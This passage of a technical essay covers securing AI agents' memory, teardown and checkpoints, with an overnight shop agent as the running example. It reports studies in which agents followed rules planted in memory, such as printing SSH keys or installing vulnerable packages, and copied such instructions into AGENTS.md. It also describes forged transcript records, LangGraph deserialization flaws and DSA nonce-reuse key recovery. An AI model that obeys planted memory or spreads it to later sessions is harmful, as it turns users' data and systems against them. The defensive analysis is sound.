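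Agents also seem to trust their own memory more than web pages. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 104 tasks that begin with contaminated memory. In each, the user makes a normal-sounding request containing a phrase such as "my standard performance testing procedure", which a rule in memory connects to something harmful. On average, 42% of these tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 9% of tasks where the malicious instructions came from outside content such as emails and web pages. Although the tasks differ in other ways too, a gap that large suggests that models have learned to be suspicious of outside text but not yet of their own notes.

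Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model overall, with unsafe outcomes in 12.9% of cases across all types of attack. It also did best against attacks that unfold over several sessions, with a rate of 24.7% compared with an average of 51%. Those figures cover more than memory, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded every run, including its own. But Niu and colleagues, who checked results by automatic text matching rather than with a model, also found it the most resistant on OpenClaw. It is reasonable to think it was among the best at resisting bad memory, but one attack in ten still succeeded.

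A model that refuses to follow a planted rule may still leave it in the files for the next session. Gadgil and colleagues put three kinds of rule into the files of a fictional software engineer and ran three sessions in a row, ten times for each combination. In the table, the number before the slash is how often the agent followed the rule in the first session, and the number after it is how often the rule was still in the files at the end.

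| Model | Print the user's SSH key | Install a package version with known security holes | Always recommend one credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 10% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 100% | 70% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 20% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Claude Opus 4.7 never printed the key or recommended the card, but it almost never removed the rules either. It typically warned the user about the credit card rule and offered to delete it, which is sensible when a person is present. If the agent runs overnight, nobody answers, and the next session may use a cheaper model that follows the rule. The two OpenAI models usually deleted the SSH rule and wrote a safety rule in its place. GPT-5.2 never installed the faulty package, but in at least one trial it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md,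 the file that Codex loads automatically.

Each cell has only ten trials, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The differences between models are often large enough to hold despite that uncertainty, but a 0% result does not show that a model is immune.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make instruction files and settings read-only for the agent and for everything it runs. The operator keeps the originals in version control, where a person has to approve changes, and copies them into each new sandbox. This blocks most of the ways a package could write a hook or an agent could save a bad standing rule. SeClaw does something similar for configuration by offering fewer settings. Six of the 10 configuration attacks by Niu and colleagues were impossible on it because the settings they targeted did not exist.

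With read-only instruction files, the agent can no longer improve its own instructions. If it learns that the shop's tests need a particular option, a person has to add that to the file. The agent also can't remove a bad rule already in the files, such as one someone copied from a public repository. GPT-5.2 removed the SSH rule in all ten trials, which it could not have done with read-only files. For an agent with production credentials, read-only files still seem worthwhile, because standing rules change rarely and a bad one affects every run.

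Memory needs a different approach because the agent must be able to write to it. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from. The harness could then let entries from the user change the agent's behavior and treat entries from web pages only as information. Gadgil and colleagues propose similar tiers, in which low-trust notes can't override safety rules. Recorded sources would also make cleanup much easier, because an operator who discovers a malicious page could delete every entry that came from it and keep the rest.

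Neither group tested this, and the evidence on labels is mixed. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of warning the model about untrusted text in the prompt, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. One of the three put markers around the web page but not around the retrieved memory, so it is weak evidence about labels on memory. Wang and colleagues changed the field that specified which record a malicious rule applied to, so that it no longer matched the record in the task. Agents saved the rule 20 percentage points less often, but those that did save it still followed it in 62.5% to 67% of cases. If a label helps only when the model takes it into account, the harness should enforce the restriction in code, for example by blocking a payment whose recipient came from low-trust memory.

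Recording sources has a drawback when the harness condenses memory. A summary has to take the trust level of its least trusted entry, or text from a web page could gain the user's authority by being summarized along with the user's instructions. Over time, much of the memory may end up with low trust. Trust tiers also don't stop false information, such as "The reimbursement goes to Harbor Clearing," which reads like a plain fact. An agent should take values like the payee from the system that officially holds them, which in the example was the expense record, and use memory only to find the record.

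A third option is to review each write before keeping it. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for the most influential files. Automatic review has worked poorly so far. SeClaw combines a memory audit with snapshot rollback, which reduced the success of memory attacks by only about one percentage point on average. Its average on all 60 persistent-state tasks was about ten points better than OpenClaw's, or roughly six tasks, but the six impossible configuration attacks account for nearly all of that difference.

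A person reviewing the notes would probably catch the rule about printing SSH keys, but might miss the request for a specific package version. That request looks like an ordinary project requirement, and Claude Opus 4.7 installed the package in 9 of 10 single-session trials. A reviewer needs to see where the text came from as well as its content, so review works best when sources are recorded. Review also takes time. The shop's agent writes perhaps one note a night, which one person can easily read, but a company with 300 agents that each save ten notes a day would have 3,000 to check daily. The instructions for the fictional engineer's assistant in *Bad Memory* illustrate how people tend to respond to this burden, telling it never to ask before a routine update because asking is annoying.

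Companies can reduce the review work by checking only the most important notes. Notes that only a product-description agent will read could be saved without review, provided the maintenance agent has a separate memory. Separate memories mean the agents share less knowledge, but they stop an agent with few permissions from passing instructions to one with many.

The last option is to have no memory at all. This removes the route that most of these experiments used, and it is easy to check. But each run then starts without the context a handover note would provide, and users have to restate their preferences. For short, separate tasks such as issuing a batch of refunds, there may be very little worth remembering. For a migration that takes several weeks, losing the notes could cause more trouble than reviewing them. An agent without memory still depends on its hooks, skills, repositories and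 base image, so the operator has to protect those either way.

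## Sanitized teardown at the end of a run

A clean start protects the next run from the last one, but it doesn't stop programs that are still running from the last run or revoke passwords that still work. A sanitized teardown does both, so that nothing from the run remains usable. Once a database password is revoked, someone who finds it in an old log file can't use it to get in.

The usual ways of ending a run each leave something usable:

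| What the operator does | What this ends | What can remain usable |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the model | New decisions | Commands already running, scheduled jobs, every credential |
| Closes the session | The conversation | Background programs, credentials, the saved transcript |
| Deletes the container | The processes and files inside it | Jobs on other machines, copies of credentials, cloud resources |
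| Revokes the agent's token | That token | Tokens derived from it, jobs that a service has already accepted |

Taking several teardown steps may still not be enough. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token and sees the process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a worker on another machine can pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase.

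### The order of the steps

Suppose the shop's agent reports at 3 a.m. that it has finished. The test copy of the order service is still running, the database credential is still in an environment variable, and the payment provider has not yet answered the last refund request. During the night, the agent also rented a temporary cloud database and filled it with production data to rehearse the migration. The shop would then take nine steps:

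1. Stop new actions. The harness makes no more model calls and refuses further tool calls. Otherwise the agent could start new work while the shop clears up the old.
2. Settle or cancel actions in flight. The harness asks the payment provider what happened to the last refund. This comes before revocation because the question may need a working credential, and because cutting off a migration halfway could leave the tables broken.
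3. End every process the run started, including the test copy. A live process could use its credentials to obtain new ones just before the shop revokes the old.
4. Revoke the credentials at the services that issued them. This also disables copies outside the sandbox.
5. Remove the cloud resources the agent created, here the rehearsal database. The shop does this with its own credential, at a point when nobody can use the agent's credential to create more.
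6. Export the permitted outputs. No process is left to change the files during copying.
7. Destroy the sandbox's disk and memory.
8. Clear the run's data from caches outside the sandbox, such as the model server's. A live agent could have filled them again.
9. Check from outside that all this worked.

This order suits a run that ended normally. If the shop suspects that an attacker controls the agent, it should revoke the credentials first, even if that breaks the migration.

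Stopping an agent can also trigger new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent was keeping a necessary service running, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

Lu recommends that test environments record every program, schedule and delegated task an agent starts, in a place the agent can't modify. The operator of a production agent needs the same record to know what to shut down. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well.

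### Processes that keep running

Cancelling a run may make the harness stop waiting without stopping the work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks by cancelling runs while a tool was working. In at least one setup of each framework, the tool's action still took effect after the framework reported the cancellation. In three frameworks, the same tool stopped cleanly when written in a form that Python could interrupt, but not when it ran in a separate thread. Time limits had similar problems. In three frameworks, the action took effect after the framework reported a timeout, and a fourth reported the timeout only once the work was done.

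If the shop cancels its agent during a refund, the customer may therefore still get the money. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that refuses any action from a cancelled run. The gate works only if every action with an outside effect must pass through it.

Background programs are harder to stop because the harness may not be able to identify the process it should end. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen experiments on the command-line versions of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini. One tested whether an agent can stop a task by its identifier. Each run began in a new container without internet access. A script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so the outcome depended only on the harness. The researchers then checked the container's process table for programs still running.

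Claude Code reported that it had stopped the task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. The identifier belonged to a wrapper around the program rather than the program itself. Codex stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping a background process, and its identifiers also belonged to a wrapper. Each system behaved the same way in all five of its runs, but the true rate of each behavior could still be as low as 57%, and the results apply only to the versions tested.

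If the shop's test copy survived this way, it could still read the database credential. The simplest remedy is to stop the whole container or virtual machine from the host, which ends everything inside it without needing a correct list of what is running. Stopping a container leaves its disk in place, so the shop can still export files afterwards. This remedy doesn't help with agents that run directly on a developer's computer, or with containers that the agent started alongside its own.

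Even carefully documented systems are often vague about teardown. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) examines how published tests of agents handle the end of a task. It notes that SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, has a time limit and a cleanup option, but that its documentation doesn't say whether everything the agent started has ended before grading.

When an operator reuses a machine, late messages meant for the old session can also reach the new one. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a system for training agents that operate a desktop, cuts off the old session's input and waits for pending saves and background work to finish before setting up the next session. It also creates new connections for that session, so delayed requests meant for the old session can't reach the new one.

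### Credentials and cloud resources

Revoking the shop's database credential at the database makes every copy useless, while deleting the environment variable removes only one copy. Many databases keep existing connections open after a password change, so the shop should close those too.

Revocation also has to reach jobs that a service accepted earlier and no longer checks. In small simulated tests, Zhu and Wang found that a scheduled job still took effect in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the operator only withdrew the authorization at its source. The job had no effect in two runs where the service carrying it out also refused anything under the old authorization. Operators can make their own services do this, but have to ask outside providers to do the same.

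Expiry limits the damage when revocation fails. If a token lasts an hour and the run ends at a random point in that hour, a missed revocation leaves the token usable for 30 minutes on average. The shop's database password doesn't expire, so a missed revocation could leave it usable for years. The shop would do better to create a new database account for each night's run, set to expire in the morning.

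Revoking a credential is different from deleting the agent's identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the end of a task as a reason to revoke, but recommends keeping a record of the identity, marked as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that old logs still make sense. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked identity may keep its registration and other systems' trust. Leaving these in place is acceptable for an agent that returns every night, but when the shop stops using the agent for good, it should remove the identity from every access list.

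Delegation makes it harder to decide how much to revoke. Suppose the shop's agent passed some tests to a second agent that also works for the developers. Shutting down every agent the first one delegated to would interrupt the developers' work. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the agents that have no other valid chain of authorization. Zhu and Wang also let the shared agent continue, but require it to switch explicitly to the developers' authorization, because it could otherwise keep acting under the authorization the shop withdrew.

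A cloud resource becomes orphaned when the run that created it ends and nobody is responsible for it. The rehearsal database costs money every day and holds customers' data. The shop can find it easily if the agent has to create resources through a tool that labels each one with the run's identifier and an expiry date. If the agent used a shell command with a broad cloud credential, someone has to search the cloud provider's logs to work out what it created.

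### When a sandbox holds nothing the agent needs

Before destroying a sandbox, the operator needs to know that it doesn't contain the only copy of something important. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, give a precise test for this. Their system saves memory by removing an agent's sandbox between actions, for example while the agent waits for the model, and rebuilding it when the next action is ready. It removes a sandbox only if four conditions hold:

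1. The conversation and the record of progress are in the controller, outside the sandbox.
2. Each action runs as a new process, and later actions don't depend on an open shell, a background service or a live connection.
3. Every file that later actions need is in a designated folder, and the system can rebuild the rest from the base image.
4. The last action and all the processes it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the result.

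The shop's agent fails the second condition while testing the patch, because its next action needs the running test copy. It meets the condition once the tests are over and the harness has stopped the copy.

When the conditions hold, TenonAgent blocks new actions, copies the designated folders to durable storage and saves a recovery record before destroying the sandbox. It makes these decisions with fixed checks, not a model. In tests with live agents, 93.4% of the points between actions met the conditions on coding tasks and 100% did on scientific data tasks. TenonAgent removed the sandbox at only about a fifth of all these points, because it does this mainly when memory is short. Each removal and rebuild took about 2 seconds on the coding tasks and 4 on the scientific ones, with no visible loss of accuracy. The share of points that meet the conditions would probably be lower for agents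 that keep one shell open throughout.

These conditions establish that the agent loses nothing it needs, but a sanitized teardown must also remove anything harmful. TenonAgent puts the saved files back into the new sandbox, so a malicious file in a designated folder returns with them. Teardown during a run and teardown at the end should also handle failures differently. If copying the files fails, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox, which makes sense for an agent that is about to continue. At the end of a run, that rule could leave a corrupted sandbox running indefinitely. In the nine steps above, a failed export leaves only a stopped disk with credentials that no longer work.

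### What leaves with the outputs

Corruption can easily leave the sandbox in the exported files, because the operator keeps them on purpose. The shop wants to keep the patch, the list of refunds and the logs. If it copies the whole project folder, it also copies any start-up hook or editor setting that a malicious package wrote there. A patch file limited to changes in the order service's code excludes those. The shop should decide what to export before the run begins, and a program outside the sandbox should copy the files without running any of them.

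The patch may still contain malicious code, and a corrupted sandbox can produce false test results, so the shop should rerun the tests in a new sandbox and have a person read the changes. It can take the list of refunds from the payment provider's records instead of the agent's spreadsheet.

In the shop's case, these checks come too late to protect customers, because the agent deployed the patch hours earlier. It would be safer if the agent only submitted the patch and a separate system deployed it after the checks. This would delay the fix, perhaps until someone wakes up to review it. For a bug that overcharges customers, the shop might reasonably deploy the fix after automatic tests overnight and have a person review it in the morning.

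### Deleting data and sanitizing it

Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where its contents are, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The guide is Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-88 and replaced the 2014 version in September 2025.

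The guide gives three methods. "Clearing" a disk typically means overwriting the storage that a user can reach. This can miss data on flash drives, because they often write new data to a different place and leave the old data where it was. "Purging" uses stronger techniques that make recovery infeasible. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, lists erasing whole blocks and destroying the encryption key among them. "Destroying" a disk means ruining the device itself.

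Cryptographic erase, which means destroying the key to encrypted data, suits rented cloud machines best because a customer can't normally overwrite or shred the provider's hardware. The customer encrypts the sandbox's disk from the start with a key used for only that run, then destroys every copy of the key at the end. Any data the agent saved elsewhere remains readable, as do earlier snapshots of the machine's memory, which may contain the same secrets.

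Revision 2 is voluntary guidance for private companies. It mainly recommends that an organization set up a sanitization program that matches methods to the sensitivity of the data. According to NIST, the revision replaces the agency's own details on most techniques with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or another standard the organization has approved. It keeps detailed guidance on cryptographic erase, including when an organization may rely on keys that someone else manages, which matters for anyone whose cloud provider holds the keys. Blancco, another erasure company, explains that the revision separates verification, which checks that the operation finished successfully, from validation, which checks that the data is actually inaccessible.

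For most operators, this step is less urgent than revocation, because recovering data from a used disk usually takes access to the hardware, while using a working credential takes only a network connection. But customer records in the rehearsal database can't be revoked, so the shop should encrypt that database with its own key too.

Copies in session transcripts are easier to overlook. When Li, Huang and colleagues had an agent delete a note, its text remained in the transcript on all three systems. Web pages that agents had fetched also stayed in the transcript in all 15 runs. The shop has to decide separately how long to keep transcripts, and whether investigators may need a copy of the disk before it destroys anything.

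### Checking from outside

A sandbox can misreport its own state, whether or not it has been corrupted. In the experiments for *Ring-0 by Default*, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run, so the researchers judged results by the state of the container rather than by the tools' reports.

Lu similarly recommends an independent verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. For the shop, a separate program could check that the database rejects the old credential, list the processes still on the host, search the cloud account for the run's label, and look up the last refund with the payment provider. Since an urgent shutdown shouldn't wait for these checks, Lu would run them afterwards.

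Some checks won't produce an answer. Zhu and Wang allow three results: the run's authority is completely shut down, something is known to still be active, or the evidence is insufficient. Even after a timeout, insufficient evidence never counts as a complete shutdown. If the payment provider doesn't respond, the shop should record the teardown as incomplete and have a person follow up on the refund.

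## Checkpoints as sensitive data

The shop's nine teardown steps deal with the state that is live when the run ends. Any checkpoints the harness saved during the night are separate copies, and they may contain the database password and the customers' orders. Revoking the password makes the saved copy of it useless, but any orders in the checkpoints stay readable.

Checkpoints create three risks: someone may read one, someone may change one before the agent loads it, or several machines may start from the same one and end up too similar.

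### What each kind of checkpoint contains

By default, LangGraph writes the full value of every part of the graph's state at each super-step, according to LangChain. Anything that enters the conversation therefore appears in every later checkpoint. If the patch node in the four-node version of the shop's agent read the 40 overcharged orders to find the bug, four of the run's six checkpoints would contain the customers' details. With one node per model call, a record that the agent reads at step 10 of a 200-step run ends up in 191 checkpoints. LangGraph also saves each node's output in a second table, which holds another copy.

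A checkpoint doesn't contain an environment variable until a command prints it. In the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, Li and colleagues asked agents to read a secret, such as an API key, from another program's environment. Codex's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. All three used the same model. The masking came from the model's behavior, not a check in the harness, so an operator shouldn't count on it. Because the researchers asked for the secret, the results don't show how often agents print one by accident. Once printed, a secret is in the transcript and every later checkpoint.

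Workspace checkpoints copy secrets from files. Cline's shadow repository includes files that the project's Git doesn't track. Developers often keep a settings file out of Git because it contains passwords, so those passwords end up in the shadow repository's history. If the agent later deletes the file, the earlier commits still contain it. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, skips files larger than 10 MB and folders such as installed packages. Those rules mainly save space, and a spreadsheet of 40 customers is far below the size limit.

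A snapshot of a whole machine also includes its memory. In the shop's sandbox, the memory holds the environment variables, the orders loaded by the test copy of the order service, and the encryption keys for that service's database connection. E2B drops open connections when it takes a snapshot, but the keys can stay in memory until the program overwrites them. Someone with both the snapshot and a recording of the network traffic could then read what passed over that connection.

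Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2005) described the general problem in *When Virtual Is Harder than Real*. A careful program destroys a key as soon as it has finished with it, but a copy of the machine's state saved before then still contains the key.

The table shows which of the shop's secrets each kind of checkpoint would capture, with the harness outside the sandbox in the E2B columns.

| Secret | LangGraph | Cline | E2B, disk and memory | E2B, disk only |
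|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and amounts for the 40 refunds | Yes, in every checkpoint after the agent reads them | Yes, in the spreadsheet and the conversation | Yes | Yes, in the spreadsheet |
| Database password in an environment variable | Only if a command printed it | Only if a command printed it or wrote it to a project file | Yes | Only if something wrote it to disk |
| Payment test key in an untracked settings file | Only if the agent opened the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
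| Keys for the open database connection | No | No | Yes | No |
| Orders loaded by the test copy of the service | No | No | Yes | Only what the service wrote to disk |

### How long the copies last

Wu and colleagues found no default limit on checkpoint history in LangGraph, Cline or E2B. Hermes has limits, and Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists the current ones.

| System | On by default? | Limit on age | Limit on number or size |
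|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Once the developer adds a checkpointer | None | None |
| Cline | Yes | None | None |
| E2B | No, the developer's code requests each snapshot | None | None |
| Hermes | No | 7 days after the project's last use | 20 per project, and 500 MB for all projects together |

Hermes can keep more checkpoint data, and for longer, than its limits suggest. The seven days count from the last time the agent worked on the project, so a project in regular use keeps its latest 20 checkpoints however old they are. When the store passes 500 MB, Hermes deletes the oldest checkpoints but always keeps at least one per project. The automatic cleanup also skips any project whose folder it can't find, because the folder might be on an unplugged drive. If a developer deletes a project folder to get rid of customer data, the copies in its checkpoints therefore remain until someone runs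 the cleanup command by hand.

The coding agent Kilo has a similar gap. According to Kilo, deleting a session does not delete its checkpoint data. A separate hourly job removes snapshots older than seven days, but only while the project is active. In both systems, the data most likely to remain is from forgotten projects.

LangGraph's server lets an operator set an expiry time, but according to LangChain's *Configure TTL*, the standard policy applies only to new threads. If the shop sets a 30-day limit today, every older conversation stays until someone deletes it. An alternative policy saves space by deleting all but the latest checkpoint, but that checkpoint contains the whole conversation so far. In long-term memory, reading an item restarts its countdown by default, so a customer note with a 30-day limit never expires if the agent looks it up every week.

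LangChain recommends pruning old checkpoints because they slow the system down and cost money to store. For an agent that handles customer data, a better reason is that pruning reduces the number of readable copies of that data. But keeping checkpoints for less time leaves fewer points to recover from, so the right limit depends partly on how quickly the shop notices a problem.

### Disclosure

Deleting a sandbox doesn't always delete its snapshots. The cloud company Vercel offers sandboxes that, by default, automatically save a snapshot of their file system when they stop. If a customer deletes the sandbox, its snapshots remain available until they expire or the customer deletes them too. E2B snapshots also outlast the original sandbox, according to E2B's *Create snapshot*. The shop's seventh teardown step, which destroys the sandbox's disk and memory, would leave an E2B snapshot from 2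 a.m. intact.

Rolling back can create another copy of sensitive data. Before Hermes restores an old checkpoint, it saves the current state so that the user can reverse the rollback. If the user rolls back to remove a file of customer records, the newest checkpoint will contain that file.

Sharing a snapshot can also expose credentials. E2B suggests that one person set up an environment interactively and take a snapshot for others to start from, but everyone who starts from it gets whatever credentials the first person had loaded. Any program with the account's API key can list the snapshots and start a sandbox from any of them.

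The most effective protection is to keep secrets out of the environment. Anthropic's proxy holds access tokens outside the sandbox, so snapshots of the sandbox don't contain them. A snapshot may still contain whatever the sandbox uses to identify itself to the proxy, and a thief who restored it could then use the tokens through the proxy. To prevent this, the proxy should refuse requests from any machine that the operator hasn't registered as running.

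The agent has to read some customer data to do its work, but the shop can limit how much. An order number and an amount are probably enough for a refund, since the payment provider already has the customer's card. A database view that leaves out names and addresses would keep them out of the transcript, the spreadsheet and the test service's memory.

A disk-only snapshot leaves out the encryption keys and most of the other contents of memory, but the agent has to restart its background services after each resume. If the agent has finished testing, it loses very little.

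Encryption protects stored copies of checkpoints, for example when someone steals a backup of the checkpoint database. In LangGraph it is optional. The developer supplies a key, typically in an environment variable of the process that runs the harness, and the checkpointer encrypts everything it saves. For LangGraph's server, LangChain recommends one key for the whole deployment in most cases, and supports separate keys for separate tenants (customers who share one installation) through custom code.

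Encryption doesn't protect checkpoints from an attacker who takes over the harness, because the harness has the key. If the harness and the sandbox share a container, as in Anthropic's first design, a memory snapshot would contain the key too. Encryption also doesn't protect a checkpoint from people who are allowed to restore it, since the platform decrypts it for them. Deciding who may restore checkpoints is therefore at least as important as choosing the cipher.

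### Tampering

A checkpoint is also input to a future run. An attacker who can change it may be able to control what the agent reads when it resumes, or run code on the machine that loads it.

Li and colleagues tested the first possibility on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They added a forged record to a saved session, using the transcript's own format, and resumed the session. All three systems loaded the record into the model's input as a user message, in eight of eight runs each. This matters because user messages are the agent's main source of legitimate instructions. The systems ignored records in the wrong format in all six runs that tested this, so they checked a record's format but not who wrote it. The forged text was harmless, and the experiment did not test how the model would respond to a malicious record.

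The attack requires write access to the user's files. An outside attacker with that access can already do a lot of damage, but the agent usually has it too. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code and Codex could both rewrite their own transcripts. A malicious web page that fools the agent once could therefore get it to leave a message in the user's name for the next session. The harm is limited because none of the three systems restored the permission mode on resume, so a forged session can't bring back a setting that turns off the prompts. Forged records are another reason to keep the manager's approval in a store that the agent can't modify.

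Loading a checkpoint can also run code. A checkpointer turns saved bytes back into the objects the program was using. If it will build any kind of object the bytes describe, an attacker who alters the bytes may get it to build one that executes a command.

Official records list three flaws of this kind in LangGraph within about seven months. *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the first, which was in an older format that the loader used as a fallback. MITRE's *LangGraph* (2026), an entry in the international catalogue of software flaws, rates the severity of the second, from March, at 6.8 out of 10. *CVE-2026-48775 Detail* (2026), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers the third, from June, which LangChain fixed in version 4.1.1 of the affected package.

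The records describe the two later flaws as secondary problems. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) calls the March flaw "post-exploitation" because the attacker first needs write access to the checkpoint store. NVD notes that in most deployments such access would already be a serious incident.

That is reasonable, but a second flaw can give an attacker the missing access. Check Point Research's *From SQLi to RCE* shows how an attacker could run code remotely by combining the March flaw with a separate one in how LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer handles searches. Teams were at risk if they hosted LangGraph themselves and let users control a filter on the saved history. LangChain's managed service was not vulnerable, and LangChain has patched the flaws. Three bugs of one type in so short a time suggest there may be others, so an operator should probably restrict who can write to the store even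 when the software is up to date.

Signatures are the standard defense against altered copies. A program outside the agent's reach signs each checkpoint when the harness saves it. The loader must verify the signature before decoding the checkpoint, because the LangGraph flaws take effect during decoding. Signing would have stopped the forged records if the agent could not use the signing key.

A valid signature shows only that the checkpoint is the one the harness saved. If a malicious package got into the shop's sandbox at 1 a.m., the 2 a.m. checkpoint contains the package and still has a valid signature.

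A signature also doesn't prove that a checkpoint is current. Someone could replace tonight's checkpoint with last Tuesday's, and the signature would still be valid. Wu and colleagues point to separate research on such attacks, which restore protected state to an authentic but outdated version. One remedy is to number the checkpoints and keep the latest number where the checkpoint store can't change it. The loader then refuses anything older unless an authorized person has chosen to roll back. Even a deliberate rollback can bring back things that should stay gone. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which single-use tokens reappeared after a restore of HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets.

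### Duplication

The third danger, repeated random numbers, can arise without an attacker inside the system. A computer's random-number generator calculates each output from a hidden internal state, so two machines with the same state produce the same "random" numbers until they receive fresh randomness. This applies to all sandboxes started from one E2B snapshot, because they start with identical memory.

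Suppose the shop wants to issue its 40 refunds faster. It takes a snapshot of a sandbox where a refund script is already running, starts two sandboxes from it and gives each one 20 customers. The script labels every request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment provider recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. If the script draws these keys from a generator it set up before the snapshot, both sandboxes produce the same 20 keys. Depending on the provider, the second batch of requests either fails or gets the responses to the first batch. If it gets those responses, the script reports success, but 20 customers don't get their refunds.

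Repeated numbers can also expose a signing key. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the signer has a secret key *x*. To sign a message with hash *h*, the signer picks a new random number *k*, calculates a value *r* from it and then calculates

*s* = (*h* + *x* *r*) / *k*

with all arithmetic modulo a public prime number. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). If two copies of a machine sign different messages with the same *k*, both signatures have the same *r*, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

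*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

Anyone who has the two signed messages can see everything on the right. Knowing *k*, they can find the secret key from *x* = (*s*₁ *k* − *h*₁) / *r*.

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that real software can reuse random numbers after a virtual machine is restored from a snapshot. By replaying snapshots, they compromised encrypted sessions in widely used web software and recovered a server's DSA key. They proposed "hedging", which combines each random number with the signing key and the message before using it. Repeating a random number is then harmless, because a different message gives a different result and the same message only produces the same signature again. Some newer signature schemes, such as Ed25519, avoid the problem by calculating *k*, the secret number used in each signature, from the key and the message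 alone.

E2B's sandboxes run on Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for creating small virtual machines. Firecracker's developers consider it insecure to resume the same saved state more than once unless something guarantees that unique values stay unique. Firecracker partly addresses this by giving each restored machine a new identifier, which prompts recent Linux kernels to reseed their own random number generators.

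The developers warn that this doesn't cover other state, such as identifiers, tokens and random numbers that a program has already drawn. The refund script would be safe if it asked the kernel for a new number each time, but not if it used its own generator. E2B recommends snapshots for parallel work but doesn't mention any of this.

The shop should therefore restart any program that has its own random number generator before a restored sandbox takes on work. It should also give each sandbox its own credentials and a new machine identity. If two sandboxes share a token, the database's logs can't show which of them made a change, and revoking the token cuts off both.

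Clean starts can have the same problem. When E2B builds a template, it restarts the operating system and then captures the long-running process, so sandboxes built from one template may also start with copies of the same memory. The safest approach is to start programs that generate keys or hold credentials only after each sandbox is running, whether it came from a template or a snapshot.

### Erasing one person's data

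The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. The company normally has a month to respond. If one of the 40 refunded customers asks the shop to do this, the shop can easily delete her row from the production database, but her name may still be in several LangGraph checkpoints, a commit in a shadow repository and the memory of a saved machine.

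The shop first has to find the copies. If the checkpoints are encrypted, it can't just search the database for her name, so a program has to load and decrypt each one. A memory snapshot is even harder to search, because her details could be almost anywhere in several gigabytes.

Removing them is also difficult, because checkpoint systems are built to keep past states. LangChain explains that editing the state in LangGraph creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged. Cline likewise records a deleted file as a new commit. LangGraph can delete a thread with all its checkpoints, but that would also discard the history of the other 39 refunds. An older version of Cline's instructions describes a button that deletes all checkpoints and every task.

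A newer storage option in LangGraph makes selective deletion harder. It saves only what changed at each step, which reduces the number of copies, but a later checkpoint may then depend on records from many steps earlier. Deleting those records can damage the checkpoint the shop wants to keep. LangChain suggests writing the full value into that checkpoint and then deleting its ancestors. For an erasure request, the shop would have to remove the customer's details from that value first, or it would copy them into the checkpoint it keeps.

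Most companies will probably rely on expiry to remove at least some customer data from checkpoints. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that erased data may remain in backups until the company overwrites them on schedule, provided the company puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. This works for a snapshot that nobody opens, but it works poorly for a checkpoint that a harness may load automatically after the next crash, because the agent would start working with the customer's details again.

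To prevent that, the shop can keep a list of erased customers, identified only by an internal number, outside the checkpoints. After every restore, it can remove those customers' data before the agent continues. This works for files and conversations but isn't practical for a running machine's memory, so the shop should delete full snapshots within days.

If the agent handled each refund in its own thread with its own encryption key, the shop could destroy one key to make that customer's saved conversation unreadable and leave the other 39 intact. The shop would have 40 keys to manage for one night's work, and it would still have to remove the customer's data from any spreadsheet that lists all the customers.

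A simpler approach is to save only the order number and have the agent look up the customer's details when it needs them. Once the shop erases the customer from the production database, the order numbers in old checkpoints can no longer be used to find those details. The shop may have to keep a record of the refund for its accounts, but it can do that in the accounting system rather than in the agent's saved state.

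## Why an exact restore can still be unsafe

Even if the shop keeps its checkpoints private, signs them and loads the one it meant to load, the agent can still go wrong after a restore. The restored copy matches the saved one exactly, but other things the agent relies on may have changed since the checkpoint was saved.

### A passing scan on infected files

Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to remove malware from a software project before release. The agent deletes the malicious code, runs a security scan on the cleaned files and records that the scan passed. Then a later step fails, and the user rolls the files back to a checkpoint from before the cleaning. The malware returns with them, but the conversation still contains the passing result. The scan appears to be done, so the agent releases the infected project.

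| Moment | Project files | Scan result in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Infected | None |
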